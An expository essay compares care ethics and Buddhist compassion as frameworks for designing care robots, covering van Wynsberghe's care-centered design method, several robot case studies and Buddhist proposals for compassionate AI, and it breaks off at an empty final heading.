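# Care Ethics, Care Robots and Buddhist Compassion: What Each Asks of a Caring Machine

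## What do care ethicists and Buddhists mean by care and compassion?

Care ethics is a moral theory that feminist writers began to develop in the 1980s. It starts from relationships of care and the needs of particular people, whereas most older Western theories start from rights, duties or the sum of happiness. Buddhist ethics is more than two thousand years older. Its chief concern is suffering, and Buddhists try to cultivate compassion, *karuṇā* in Sanskrit and Pāli, for every being that can suffer. Writers in both traditions have recently begun to discuss care robots.

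A care robot is a machine that helps look after people who are ill, old, disabled or otherwise vulnerable, in a hospital, a care home or their own home. Some lift patients or carry medicines; others remind people to take a pill, or keep them company. They appeal to governments partly because care workers are scarce. In *Democratic Caring and Global Responsibilities for Care* (2013), the political theorist Joan Tronto noted that Japan had favored such technology over bringing in foreign carers, but had also had to negotiate a treaty with the Philippines to ease its nursing shortage.

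Care ethicists became interested in robots because a robot that lifts or bathes a patient enters a relationship they had spent decades describing. One of them, Aimee van Wynsberghe, turned the theory into a design method. Buddhist writers reasoned instead that if the point of ethics is to relieve suffering wherever it occurs, a machine that could relieve some of it is worth considering, and a few have proposed machines guided by karuṇā. Robots are not the main topic of Buddhist writing on technology, though. The short section on AI in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics in Indian Buddhism*, for example, deals with the capture of people's attention and the trade in their data.

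Suppose a nurse comes to wash a man who has had a stroke and cannot wash himself. He is frightened and pulls his arm away from the cloth. A care ethicist and a Buddhist would probably approve of much the same behavior from the nurse, but they would describe what is happening in different terms, and the difference starts to matter when a machine does the washing.

### Care ethics

Care ethics began as an objection to a way of measuring moral development. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg held that moral reasoning develops through six stages. At stage one, children obey to escape punishment, and at stage two they trade favors. At stage three people seek approval, and at stage four they uphold law and order. At stage five they reason from a social contract, and at stage six from universal principles such as justice and respect for persons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's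 *Feminist Ethics*, women in the Kohlbergian research that Carol Gilligan knew best rarely got past stage three, while men routinely reached stage four and even five. Gilligan, whom Kohlberg had mentored, argued in her 1982 book *In a Different Voice* that the scale was at fault.

Her best-known case is a pair of interviews, which she recounts in *Images of Relationship* (2005), a reprint of the book's second chapter. Jake and Amy were bright eleven-year-olds in the same sixth-grade class. An interviewer gave both children one of Kohlberg's standard dilemmas, in which a man named Heinz cannot afford the drug that would save his wife's life and the druggist will not lower the price. The interviewer asked each child whether Heinz should steal the drug.

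Jake said Heinz should steal the drug because a life is worth more than money. He reasoned that the druggist could earn his thousand dollars from someone else, and that a judge would agree. He thought the dilemma was "sort of like a math problem with humans." Amy said Heinz shouldn't steal the drug, but that his wife shouldn't die either. If he stole it, he might go to jail, and then he couldn't get her more if she got sick again. Amy thought he should talk it out and find some other way to raise the money. The interviewer kept returning to the question, and she grew less sure of herself.

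On Kohlberg's scale, Jake's answers scored as a mixture of stages three and four, and Amy's as a mixture of two and three, a full stage lower. Gilligan thought Amy had answered a different question. Jake was deciding whether Heinz should act, while Amy assumed Heinz must do something for his wife and was working out what. To Amy, the problem was the druggist's failure to respond to a dying woman, and the solution was to get him to respond.

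Two children can't show how boys and girls differ in general, and Gilligan wrote that she had chosen Amy more to raise a problem of interpretation than to illustrate a sex difference. She had first heard the "different voice" in a study of twenty-nine women making decisions about abortion, with no men for comparison. Amy also arguably changes the problem, since the druggist in the story has already refused. But the objection to the scale doesn't require much data. If a psychologist ranks answers by how far they rest on general principles, someone who looks first at who needs whom will score low even if her thinking is good.

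According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other critics agree that care matters but deny that the idea is new, because Western philosophers have long valued benevolence alongside justice. Some add that a principle such as "aid the needy" is more reliable than a feeling. This point has some force on a hospital ward, where a nurse must also wash the patients she doesn't warm to.

In *Caring* (1984), the philosopher of education Nel Noddings called the two people in a caring relation the one-caring and the cared-for. In her account, caring starts with engrossment, an open attention to what the other person is feeling and trying to express. In *Caring in education*, she distinguishes this from diagnosis, which measures someone against a standard fixed beforehand. In an extract in TRU Pressbooks' *Feminist Ethics*, she also distinguishes it from putting oneself in the other's shoes,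 a kind of empathy that she says projects the carer onto the other person when the carer ought to be receiving him. After engrossment comes motivational displacement, in which the carer's own projects recede and her energy flows toward what the cared-for needs.

The nurse may have six more patients to wash before ten o'clock. She is engrossed when she stops thinking about them and takes in that this man is afraid. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics*, Noddings held that the carer and the person cared for both have obligations, though different ones, and that the duty to care is strongest toward those who can respond, which made distant strangers a difficulty for her theory.

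Noddings writes about the encounter, while Tronto covers the whole job of caring, including the parts that happen away from the bedside. In *Creating Caring Institutions*, Tronto (2010) repeats the definition that she and Berenice Fisher had published twenty years before, on which caring covers all the things people do to "maintain, continue, and repair" their world, with the aim of making life there as good as it can be. Fisher and Tronto count people's bodies and their sense of self as parts of this world, along with their surroundings. Critics find the definition far too broad, since nearly every human activity fits it. Diemut Bubeck proposed a narrower definition, on which care meets a need face to face, and the need must be one that the person couldn't possibly meet alone. She counts anything else as service, so washing the stroke patient is care, but running a bath for a healthy man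 who doesn't feel like doing it himself is service.

Fisher and Tronto divided caring into four phases. In *Moral Boundaries*, Tronto drew a moral quality from each phase and called these qualities the ethical elements of care.

| Phase | What it involves | Element | At the bedside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring about | Noticing that someone has a need | Attentiveness | The nurse sees that the man needs a wash, and that he is afraid |
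| Taking care of | Accepting responsibility for meeting the need | Responsibility | She makes it her business that he gets a wash he can bear |
| Care-giving | Doing the work | Competence | She warms the water and supports his weak arm |
| Care-receiving | The response of the person who gets the care | Responsiveness | He stops pulling away, or he doesn't, and she tries something else |

(The labels can trip a reader up. In 2010 Tronto called the second phase "caring for," a phrase that Noddings uses for hands-on care.)

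A checklist of nursing tasks would cover the third row and perhaps the first, but it would probably miss the fourth. A patient may end up clean but have had a miserable time, and the nurse has to watch how he reacts, or ask him, to find out. Tronto names two persistent dangers in care. Paternalism is when carers assume they know better than the people in their charge what those people need, and parochialism is when carers come to prefer those who are closer to them. Responsiveness is some protection against paternalism. *Care ethics in theory and practice* (Parra Jounou and Tronto, 2024), a conversation between the two, discusses care as universal but also deeply personal, because each of us wants to receive it in a different way. For example, some patients want the nurse to chat while she works and others don't.

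Tronto later added a fifth phase, "caring with." A response to care reveals new needs, so the process begins again, and over time people come to expect that others will keep taking part. The virtues of this phase are trust and solidarity. By his third week on the ward, the stroke patient may fear the cloth less because the nurses have kept coming back and been gentle each time. Tronto was thinking mainly of citizens, who develop solidarity when they see that they are better off caring together than alone.

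Care ethicists disagree about whether care is something one feels or something one does. Tronto grants that feeling is part of it, but she argues that treating care as a disposition makes it easy to sentimentalize and easy to leave to women at home. The philosopher Virginia Held holds that care is both a practice and a value. It is a kind of labor and also an ideal for judging that labor, so a nurse can do care work uncaringly. Held denies that care is fundamentally a disposition like compassion or benevolence; she thinks the word describes a relation between people better than it describes a trait in one of them. Eva Kittay, who writes about those who look after people unable to meet their own basic needs, shares Held's worry that describing care as a virtue hides the work involved. Michael Slote, by contrast, equates care with an attitude of empathy.

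### Buddhist compassion

Buddhists begin with the problem of *duḥkha*, usually translated as "suffering," though it covers everything from physical pain to the unease of being attached to things that won't last. Garfield (2014), in *Engaging Buddhism*, sets out the early teaching of the four noble truths, on which the rest depends. Duḥkha pervades life. It arises from confusion, attraction and aversion. People can end it by removing these causes. The way to do so is the eightfold path, which runs from correct view and intention through speech and action to meditation.

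The man in the bed has several kinds of duḥkha at once. His shoulder hurts and he is afraid of the cloth. He may also be clinging to an idea of himself as someone who never needed help, which a Buddhist would count as duḥkha too. If the job disgusts the nurse or she is impatient to finish, that would also count. Her aversion is unpleasant for her and likely to make things worse for him.

Buddhists trace these causes to most people's mistaken assumption that they have a lasting, separate self that owns their experiences. According to the doctrine of non-self (*anātman*), a person is instead a rapidly changing stream of mental and physical events, linked by cause and effect. The related doctrine of interdependence, or dependent origination, holds that everything arises from causes and conditions outside itself. Kwan, in *Care Ethics*, calls the resulting view of persons radically relational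 and sees an affinity with care ethics. Garfield draws the practical conclusion that, because one person's happiness depends on the acts and attitudes of countless others, nobody can solve even their own suffering while ignoring everyone else's.

Śāntideva, an Indian author of the seventh and eighth centuries, used non-self to argue for altruism. We all think our own future suffering is worth preventing. If there is no self, that suffering belongs to nobody, so the reason to prevent it can't be that it is ours. The reason must be that suffering is bad, and this holds wherever suffering occurs. The argument removes one ground for putting oneself first, but it is weaker as a proof than it looks. Someone who accepted non-self might conclude that no suffering matters, their own included, unless they already agreed that suffering is bad in itself. The argument also doesn't rule out looking after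 oneself, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people often know their own needs best and have the best means of meeting them.

Buddhists cultivate compassion through training, since argument alone makes few people compassionate. They train four attitudes, called the four immeasurables, which they try to extend to all beings without limit. Loving-kindness (*mettā*) is the wish that others be happy. Compassion (*karuṇā*) is the wish that they be free of suffering. Sympathetic joy (*muditā*) is gladness, without envy, at other people's happiness and good qualities. Equanimity (*upekkhā*) is the ability to see people and situations without preference or prejudice, which lets a person feel the other three toward everyone equally.

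The nurse's ordinary goodwill toward the man is a form of loving-kindness. Karuṇā is her response to his fear, and it includes doing something about it. Garfield sees the readiness to act as so much a part of karuṇā that he translates the word as "care." He supports this by deriving it from a Sanskrit root meaning "to act." He concedes in a footnote that the derivation may be spurious, but adds that Buddhists have traditionally emphasized action when explaining the word. Sympathetic joy is what she feels when he manages to wash his own face, whereas a nurse who liked being needed might feel a little disappointed. Equanimity lets her stay steady if he hits her and give him the same attention she gives the charming patient in the next bed.

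Buddhists treat equanimity as the opposite of indifference, though the two are easy to confuse. Indifference is one of their "three poisons," along with attraction and aversion, and they connect it closely with ignorance. People are indifferent to whatever neither flatters nor threatens them, so they ignore it. An indifferent nurse would not notice that the man was afraid, while a nurse with equanimity would notice at once and stay calm.

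Compassion is more central in some kinds of Buddhism than in others. In early Buddhism, and in the Theravāda tradition that continues its ideal in Sri Lanka and Southeast Asia, most practitioners aspire to become an arhat, a saint who reaches nirvana and is not reborn. Compassion is one of the qualities they cultivate on the way. A small minority, called bodhisattvas, take the longer path to becoming a Buddha. In the Mahāyāna, the later movement that is now the main form of Buddhism in China, Japan, Korea and Vietnam, every serious practitioner takes the bodhisattva vow, a promise to become a Buddha in order to help all beings. Mahāyāna Buddhists generally hold that Buddhas keep helping until every sentient being is free. Garfield thinks the most important innovation in Mahāyāna ethics was to make karuṇā the central moral value. Making it central also creates a demand for skillful means (*upāya*),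 the practical know-how to help effectively, because a compassionate wish that leads nowhere isn't yet genuine compassion. Mahāyāna writers also accused followers of the older path of seeking nirvana for themselves alone. That may well be unfair, since Theravāda Buddhists widely practice the four immeasurables, and the Discourse on Lovingkindness is among the scriptures they recite most often.

### What kind of ethics is it?

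Scholars disagree about what sort of moral theory this is. Most Buddhist authors laid down rules and described virtues without asking what tied them together. Śāntideva is an exception, and scholars who read Buddhist ethics as consequentialist, judging acts by their results, rely heavily on him. He wrote that a bodhisattva must strive to stop all the present and future suffering of all sentient beings, and must cause a small pain where this prevents a great one. This closely resembles utilitarianism, but he is one author, and other Buddhists give intention a weight that utilitarians would not. In one story, a man's gift of food gave the Buddha fatal dysentery. The Buddha told his followers not to condemn the man, because he had meant well and didn't know that the food was bad.

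Damien Keown proposed in 1992 that Buddhist ethics, at least in the Theravāda, is closer to Aristotle's. In his reading, nirvana takes the place of human flourishing, and the virtues are good as means to nirvana or parts of it. Karma makes it hard to find a case that would decide between him and the consequentialists. On the traditional view, acts meant to benefit others also bring happiness to the person who does them. The best act for the world is therefore nearly always the best act for one's own progress, so one can't tell which was the aim.

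Charles Goodman and Mark Siderits have each tried to combine the two readings. Goodman counts both virtue and happiness among the good consequences that people should promote. Siderits judges character traits by their consequences, so a good trait is one that promotes the happiness of sentient beings. Javier Hidalgo suggested in 2022 that the right reading depends on how far a person has advanced. On his view, beginners still believe in a self and have reason to work on their own virtues, while those who have seen through that belief treat all suffering as equally bad.

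Garfield thinks that none of the Western categories fits Buddhist ethics, which he sees as mainly a training of perception. By the time the nurse considers what to do, she has already seen the man as a nuisance or as someone in distress, felt drawn to him or put off, and started to respond. These reactions are automatic, but practice can change them, and Garfield thinks moral development consists mostly of changing them. He and Charles Hallisey also doubt that any general principle covers every case. Their view suits the variety of Buddhist texts but offers little help when two values conflict.

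The readings differ over a nurse who washes the man gently while inwardly recoiling from him. For a strict utilitarian, her recoil matters only to the extent that it causes suffering, to him or to her, now or later. For Garfield, she does not yet see the man properly.

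## How does care ethics become a method for designing robots?

An engineer who accepts all four of Tronto's elements still doesn't know what to build, because attentiveness is a quality of the nurse rather than a component. In her doctoral thesis, *Designing robots with care*, van Wynsberghe (2012) asked how people could design and use care robots to support the fundamental values in care. She did not try to settle whether such robots are good or bad in general. She conceded that almost any care practice looks better in theory with a human carer than with a robot, but human carers often fall short of the ideal, and some patients suffer abuse.

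### Turning values into requirements

Van Wynsberghe built on value-sensitive design (VSD), a method that Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed for computer systems. They assume that a technology promotes some values and hinders others whenever people use it. For instance, a patient database that all staff can open is convenient but bad for privacy, whether or not its programmers considered this. Designers should therefore identify the values at stake early and treat them as requirements, alongside cost and speed. This takes conceptual work on what the values mean, empirical work with the people affected, and technical work on which features help or harm the values.

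Value-sensitive design (VSD) came with a standard list of thirteen values, but the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objected that it lacked a moral theory for deciding which values matter. In care-centered VSD (CCVSD), care ethics fills that gap. Van Wynsberghe (2016) grants in *Service robots, care ethics, and design* that a theory of duties or of consequences could fill it instead. She uses Tronto's four elements as her values. In her lecture slides, *Understanding the complexity of care in context*, she also considers values from the World Health Organization, such as patient safety and human dignity, and from a nursing home's mission statement. She holds that the four elements cover all of these values or have a counterpart for each. Safety fits easily under competence, but dignity is harder to match to one of the elements.

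The framework has five components, which tell a designer what to look at:

- The *context* is the hospital ward, nursing home or private home where the care takes place.
- The *practice* is the particular activity, such as lifting, bathing, feeding or delivering sheets.
- The *actors* are everyone and everything involved, for example a nurse, a patient and a robot.
- The *type of robot* depends on whether it assists a carer, enables someone to do more, or replaces the carer.
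- The *manifestation of the moral elements* is the way attentiveness, responsibility, competence and the patient's response show up in what people do.

The last of these takes the most work. When a nurse bathes a patient in bed, she draws the curtain to give him privacy. She chats to him as she gets ready, and he begins to trust her. She shows her competence by getting the temperature of the water and the force of her hand right. If a designer describes bathing as removing dirt from skin, the description leaves out the curtain and the chat, and the robot's design probably will too.

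A researcher who follows the method starts on the ward before any robot arrives. She describes the practice in detail as nurses actually carry it out, since an idealized account would hide the places where a robot could help. She then works out how each element appears in the practice and who is responsible for what. Next she describes the robot's appearance, its abilities and how much it relies on a human operator. She describes the practice again with the robot in it, watching it in use if she can and imagining its intended use if she can't. She compares the two descriptions to see how the robot affects people's roles, their relationships and the four elements. Finally, she recommends changes to the robot, to the way the hospital introduces it, or to policy.

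Researchers can use the method retrospectively, on a robot that already exists, or prospectively, while a team is still designing one. Early in development they can reconsider the whole interface or how much the robot does on its own, but later they may only be able to adjust a few details of hardware or software.

### Reciprocity in place of responsiveness

Van Wynsberghe's list of elements differs from Tronto's in one word. She usually writes "reciprocity" where Tronto writes "responsiveness," though the diagram of the framework in her 2016 paper keeps Tronto's term. The change is important to van Wynsberghe's argument.

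Tronto's word covers even a response that the patient doesn't intend, such as a flinch. Van Wynsberghe argues that care is something both parties must do together intentionally. She reasons that needs differ from person to person and change from hour to hour, so the care-receiver has to tell the carer about them.

From this she draws two conditions for calling something a care practice. First, it must respond to a need, meaning something a person can't survive or be well without. Water is a need but beer is a want, so a bartending robot does not qualify. Second, the carer must meet that need through a reciprocal interaction. A tomato-picking robot fails this condition because a tomato does not intentionally signal that it is ripe. A milking robot passes because the cow walks up to it to relieve the swelling in her udder. If a practice fails either condition, van Wynsberghe says, designers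 should not use CCVSD to evaluate the robot.

Infants and patients in a coma can't meet the second condition. A baby who stops crying when fed, for example, is not knowingly telling anyone that it has had enough. Van Wynsberghe stresses that infants and coma patients need and deserve care, but she also says that both conditions apply inside healthcare as well as outside it. Taken strictly, her method covers a robot that milks cows but not one that turns unconscious patients in intensive care. This is an odd result for a method founded on care ethics, since these patients are about as dependent as people get. Going back to Tronto's word would avoid it, because a nurse can watch an unconscious patient's skin and breathing and adjust her care.

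The stronger word is still useful for sorting robots by how they affect the exchange between people. A robot that delivers supplies around an office may leave that exchange unchanged. A telepresence robot, which lets distant colleagues see and talk to each other, may improve it. A robot waiter may eliminate it. Van Wynsberghe also allows that a sufficiently intelligent robot might itself become a reciprocal partner, but she left that case for later work. She says a team designing a new robot should aim to preserve or improve the exchange between people.

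### Three ways to lift a patient

In van Wynsberghe's lifting example, nursing home staff already use a mechanical lift. The nurse uses a remote control to raise the patient from the bed and lower him into a chair. She stays in the room but does not touch him, and they can't make eye contact because he is high in the air and she is watching the remote.

She compares this with two robots. RI-MAN, from the Riken institute in Japan, lifts a patient on its own. HAL (Hybrid Assistive Limb), made by Cyberdyne, is an exoskeleton that takes some of the weight while the nurse wearing it lifts the patient. The table shows who or what supplies each element in van Wynsberghe's analysis.

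| Element | Mechanical lift | RI-MAN | HAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | The nurse, though the remote competes with the patient for her attention | The robot | Nurse and patient together |
| Responsibility | Nurse and lift; the patient trusts the lift because he trusts the nurse and the institution | The robot | Nurse and robot |
| Competence | The lift gets the angle and speed right but has no social skill | The robot | Nurse and robot; she has to master the device |
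| Reciprocity | The nurse, who is there to judge when the lift is complete | The robot | Nurse and patient together |

With RI-MAN, the patient loses human touch, eye contact and conversation during the lift. Van Wynsberghe's main worry is that a patient who puts his trust in the robot instead of the nurse may not trust the nurse later. A patient who has learned to trust a nurse in small physical matters is more likely to be honest with her about his symptoms and to take his medicine. Van Wynsberghe concludes that HAL is ethically sound for hospitals and nursing homes, and suggests that RI-MAN might have a place in the home.

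HAL also seems to preserve more contact between nurse and patient than the mechanical lift does. An ethicist who started from the fear of robots replacing people could easily miss this, because the lift already in use has taken the nurse's hands off the patient. The argument about trust is plausible, but it is a causal claim, and the slides offer no measurements to support it. HAL also needs a nurse each time a patient is lifted. It may protect her back, but it does little for a home that can't find enough nurses, where patients without RI-MAN may realistically face a long wait in bed.

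### A robot for urine samples

In *A method for integrating ethics into the design of robots*, van Wynsberghe (2013) proposes the "wee-bot" as an example of prospective design. It is meant for children with cancer, whose urine hospital staff have to collect and test during chemotherapy. The drugs leave toxins in the urine that can pass through the skin, and nurses often put themselves at risk because they have no time to put on protective clothing.

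*When Should We Use Care Robots?* (Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe, 2015) describes how the robot would work. It drives itself to the child's room and waits for the nurse to signal that she is there. It then goes into the bathroom and takes the sample from the toilet or a waste container, never from the child's body. When it comes out, it checks again that the nurse is present and tells her it has the sample. She decides whether to send the robot to the laboratory or have it run the test and pass the results to the oncologist. Either way, she knows the sample has been collected and is responsible for getting the results to the oncologist.

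Both checks are meant to preserve the nurse's attentiveness and responsibility. An engineer interested only in efficiency would probably have left them out, since the robot could collect the urine faster without them. But the checks can confirm only that the nurse is standing by the door, not whether she is talking to the child or has pressed the button and is looking at her phone. Van Wynsberghe also describes the signals between nurse and robot as the reciprocal interaction in this design, which is quite different from the exchange between carer and patient that made reciprocity important in the first place.

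### Which tasks can a robot take over?

The wee-bot is possible because collecting urine can be separated from the rest of the nurse's work. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe built a general test on this separation, called the nature-of-activities approach. Santoni de Sio and other colleagues had first used the approach to discuss performance-enhancing drugs and devices.

They distinguish two kinds of point an activity can have. In a goal-directed activity, such as surgery or driving to work, the main point is a result outside the activity. In a practice-oriented activity, the point lies largely in doing it. Someone running a lap of a track isn't trying to get somewhere, and friends who meet for a drink want to spend time together, not only to drink and exchange news. Most care has both kinds of point, and which one stands out depends on how the care is described. The philosopher Elizabeth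 Anscombe gave the example of a man moving a handle up and down, who is at the same time contracting his muscles, pumping water and doing his job.

To apply the test, a designer describes the task in fine detail, asks what each part is for, and looks for parts done wholly or mainly for an outside result. A robot may do those parts, provided it does not also take over the parts whose value lies in doing them. Collecting a urine sample from a toilet passes easily because the sample is for a medical test, the work endangers the nurse, and she can stay in touch with the child without doing it.

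Lifting is a harder case because the movement that gets a patient into his wheelchair also lets the nurse look him in the eye, check his physical and neurological condition and earn his trust. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe would let the patient choose between a nurse and a robot, because they consider two views of lifting legitimate. Some patients see it only as a way of getting from the bed to the chair, and might prefer a machine they can use without help to a compassionate nurse. Others value the contact and may reasonably refuse even a safer and more efficient robot. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe add that nursing homes can't go along with every preference, and that a lifting robot should not obey a patient who asks to be dropped off a balcony. They also worry that institutions that have paid for robots will use them on everybody, so patients who want a human being need protection.

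This changes the verdict on lifting. In the slides, HAL was preferable to RI-MAN because it kept nurse and patient in contact, but here a patient of sound mind may decline that contact. That seems right for an adult who values independence. It helps less with the many people in nursing homes whose dementia prevents them from saying which kind of lifting they want.

The test also has a weakness when managers apply it repeatedly. Nearly every care task, if divided into small enough parts, contains some part with a purely external goal. A hospital could hand fifty such parts to robots, each with a good justification, and leave its nurses little reason to enter the room.

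### Does the method need principles?

Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability*, object that Tronto and van Wynsberghe try to do without general principles. They also have doubts about rules, because a robot ordered to protect people might stop them from doing anything at all to keep them from getting hurt. But a robot that learns good behavior only from experience will learn slowly and make mistakes on the way. Care ethicists also rely on the carer's sympathy, which robots don't have. A good nurse can do without a rulebook because she can rely on her character. Pirni and colleagues would program a robot with a few principles as a substitute for the character it lacks.

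They propose two principles, autonomy and vulnerability. Following Kant, they take autonomy to mean acting on principles that the other people involved could also accept, rather than doing whatever one likes. By vulnerability they mean the dependence on others that all people share, including healthy ones. They call these principles "orientative" because the principles guide behavior without dictating particular acts. The robot would also adjust to people's approval and disapproval, which would give it a kind of synthetic sensitivity.

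Suppose an old woman who has fallen twice this month insists on walking to the bathroom alone. Her autonomy is a reason for the robot to keep out of her way, and her vulnerability is a reason for it to offer her an arm or call someone. Pirni and colleagues say that neither principle may take priority, even in extreme conflicts, so the robot cannot decide what to do. They had criticized rule-based robots for much the same problem. Learning from approval is also risky, because a patient who hates being washed will approve of a robot that skips the wash. They leave the engineering aside in this paper, but the same five authors had started on it in *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI*, which also builds on CCVSD.

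Van Wynsberghe had already published much of a reply in 2016. She says there that her subject is the ethics of designers, users and regulators, not an ethics for robots themselves. Her analysis starts from roles and relationships but still requires weighing consequences and duties. On this view HAL needs no principles, because the nurse wearing it has a character and can use her judgment. The reply works less well for RI-MAN, because the more a robot does unsupervised, the more its designers must decide in advance what it should do when a patient says no.

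### How far have people tried it?

CCVSD has been discussed more than it has been used. Coghlan, Lederman and Waycott, who study aged-care robots at the University of Melbourne, describe it as influential. *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices*, a critique of how it treats care work, calls it arguably the most developed attempt to apply care ethics to assistive robots. Schoenhofer, van Wynsberghe and Boykin (2019), in *Engaging Robots as Nursing Partners in Caring*, combined it with a theory of nursing to guide nurses who share their work with robots. Yet Vetter, Dobrosovestnova and colleagues (2024), in *From care practices to speculative vignettes*, knew of no empirical study that had followed the method. Other researchers had extended it, for instance by adding touch, or had cited it as related work without following it.

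Vetter and colleagues worked with a non-profit care provider in Austria to fill the gap. They shadowed seven care workers for four to eight hours each and interviewed six care workers. They then turned the components of the framework into a set of cards and held three workshops, each with one care worker and one care-home resident. In total, seven care workers and three residents took part in the interviews and workshops.

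They departed from van Wynsberghe by letting participants say what good care was and drawing themes from the answers, rather than sorting the answers under Tronto's elements. Some themes would fit well with Tronto's account, such as trust that grows through time and routine, and the emotional and reciprocal side of care. Others were negotiation between the people involved and the part that objects play in care. Another was care workers' care for themselves, which is easy to miss if one looks only at how well a nurse attends to her patient.

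The researchers used these themes to write six speculative vignettes, short fictional scenes in which a robot's arrival brings out the tensions in a care situation. The vignettes are meant to start a discussion, and nobody built or tested a robot. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their findings mostly reflect the care workers' point of view. They also left out residents with moderate or severe dementia, for whom the workshops were unsuitable.

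In Germany, Mirbeth, Ohneberg and Eberl (2024), in *Symbiosis of Technology and Ethics*, built the five components into interviews for ReduSys, a project to develop robotic systems for hospital care. They interviewed 23 people (nine patients, seven nurses, six other health professionals and one relative). Participants feared that patients would lose human contact, and they wanted robots to supplement nurses, not replace them. One participant worked with severely ill patients who wake only gradually, and wondered whether a robot's speech might frighten them. The results are preliminary, and the researchers planned to repeat the interviews after testing the technology in a clinic. Comparing the two sets of interviews would come much closer to the before-and-after analysis that van Wynsberghe had in mind.

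### An attempt to make it usable by engineers

The most detailed trial so far is *From Moral Will to Moral Skill* (Landuyt, 2026), a mechanical engineering thesis at Delft. Landuyt worked inside Heemskerk Innovative Technology, a small Dutch robotics company with a background in nuclear technology and remote-controlled machines. The robot was the PAL Tiago, which has arms, a wheeled base that can move in any direction and a laser scanner near the floor. Landuyt gave it the role of a porter carrying supplies or waste along corridors, and asked how it should behave when it meets people there.

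He first drew on interviews with 19 people, including engineers and care staff. The four engineers he interviewed at the company wanted to help patients, though he had half expected them not to care about ethics. They did not know how to turn their wish to help into a specification. One said of the patient's experience, "Because you cannot measure it, it is difficult to take into account." Another admitted that the team left such questions until the last moment because it had no structure for them.

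Nurses and engineers also used the same words for different things. To the nurses, attentiveness meant reading a patient's body, while the engineers thought of a sensor that detects an obstacle or a patient leaving the bed. The nurses considered a robot competent if patients trusted it enough to walk behind it, whereas for the engineers it had to complete its task. On reciprocity, one nurse said she preferred "care with the coffee included." An engineer thought such things were nice to have but less important.

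Landuyt then found a gap in Van Wynsberghe's six-step method. A researcher using it describes the robot and later evaluates the practice with the robot in it, but no step covers the months in between, when engineers write code and run simulations. Engineers usually adapt existing software, and its default settings favor efficiency unless someone changes them. In the company's simulator, the animated people appeared on screen but often did not register as obstacles, so Landuyt had to write extra software before the simulated robot could take people into account.

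He rearranged the six steps into a repeating cycle of exploration, development and integration. He also added a hierarchy, adapted from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, that breaks a value down into norms and then into technical requirements. Attentiveness became the ability to tell people from objects and give people priority. Responsiveness became "kinematic legibility," meaning that people can tell from the robot's movements where it is about to go. These are sensible requirements for a robot in a corridor, but responsiveness is now a property of the robot's path rather than the patient's reaction. The three values at the top of the hierarchy include justice, which is not one of Tronto's four elements, but leave out reciprocity, which van Wynsberghe made a condition of care.

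To meet the requirements, Landuyt replaced the standard navigation software, Nav2, with a planner based on an existing idea called social momentum. Every twentieth of a second it generates 250 possible paths, looks three seconds ahead and picks a path with a low total cost:

total cost = (goal weight × goal cost) + (safety weight × obstacle cost) + (social weight × momentum cost)

The momentum cost is calculated from the positions and velocities of the robot and the person. Its sign depends on which side they pass each other on, so a robot that starts to pass on the left and then swerves right incurs a sudden penalty. Landuyt also stopped the robot from sliding sideways, even though it moves very efficiently that way, because people couldn't tell where it was going.

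The code he had inherited contained fixed weights of 11 for keeping to a consistent passing side and 2 for progress toward the goal. He concludes that the robot's code gave politeness five and a half times the priority of efficiency. That follows only if the two terms are on the same scale, but he is right that a programmer had made an ethical choice and buried it in the source code.

Finally, he had 20 people compare the two planners in a busy hallway, a narrow passage and an emergency. Seven were care workers, four were support staff, three were engineers, three were managers, one was a doctor and two were user or support representatives, so people who receive care had little say in the test. In the two everyday scenarios, the social planner moved much more smoothly than Nav2. Its median jerk, a measure of how abruptly acceleration changes, was about 3 to 4 m/s³, against 12 to 14 for Nav2.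 It took a longer route in the narrow passage, and it often came within 45 centimeters of people, which Landuyt counts as intimate distance.

People from hospitals nevertheless preferred Nav2 in the hallway and the passage. It kept to its lane and they knew what to expect, while they found the social planner's detours erratic or inefficient. People from elderly care preferred the social planner because they saw its detours as attention to the residents, and Nav2's stopping and waiting as a lack of reciprocity. Both groups preferred the social planner in the emergency. With 20 people, the split is only suggestive, but it supports van Wynsberghe's decision to make context a separate component.

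Landuyt concludes that no single setting will work, and he offers separate guidelines for hospitals and care homes. They need more work before an engineer could use them. One table gives the robot a narrow safety margin in hospitals and a wide one in care homes, but a later summary reverses them. Under the care-home guideline, the robot should also stop rather than steer around people, although the people from elderly care had disliked that Nav2 stopped and waited.

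## What have Buddhist writers proposed that a compassionate machine should do?

Buddhist writers on AI mostly start by describing what moves a compassionate being to act, then ask how an engineer might build a similar motive into a machine. Van Wynsberghe starts instead with a task on a ward and asks how a robot would change it. The Buddhist proposals are broader than hers and less specific about hardware, and several concern AI in general, with care robots as one possible use.

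Buddhist writers' interest in machines predates current AI. In *The anthropomorphization of AI and the concept of Buddhist compassion*, Miao (2026) counts the Japanese engineer Masahiro Mori, who wrote *The Buddha in the Robot*, among the earliest to connect technology with the humanities. But until recently almost nobody had said what a programmer should do with these ideas.

### The bodhisattva vow as a goal

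In *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022) propose the bodhisattva vow as a design principle for AI. They define stress as the gap between an agent's current state and its optimal one, care as concern for relieving stress, and intelligence as the capacity to find and seek that relief. By these definitions, even a bacterium that manages the sugar around it has a small degree of care. They compare agents by the largest goals, in space and time, that each can pursue. A dog probably can't care about something happening a hundred miles away in two months, while people have goals that outlast their own lives. A bodhisattva's concern covers all beings at all times, so an agent that took the vow seriously would have to become more intelligent to pursue it.

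An engineer building this would start with the control loops that robots already have, such as the one that sends a robot to its charger when its battery runs low. Doctor and colleagues would turn some of the sensors outward, so that the robot responds to a resident's thirst as it does to its own low battery. This might work for thirst, if the robot can measure it, but nobody knows the optimal level of company for a 90-year-old widow. The link between wider care and greater intelligence is also doubtful. Doctor and colleagues distinguish what an agent cares about from what it can physically affect, and a robot could have the compassionate wish, detecting the distress of everyone in the building, but lack the skillful means to help any of them.

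### Boundless care

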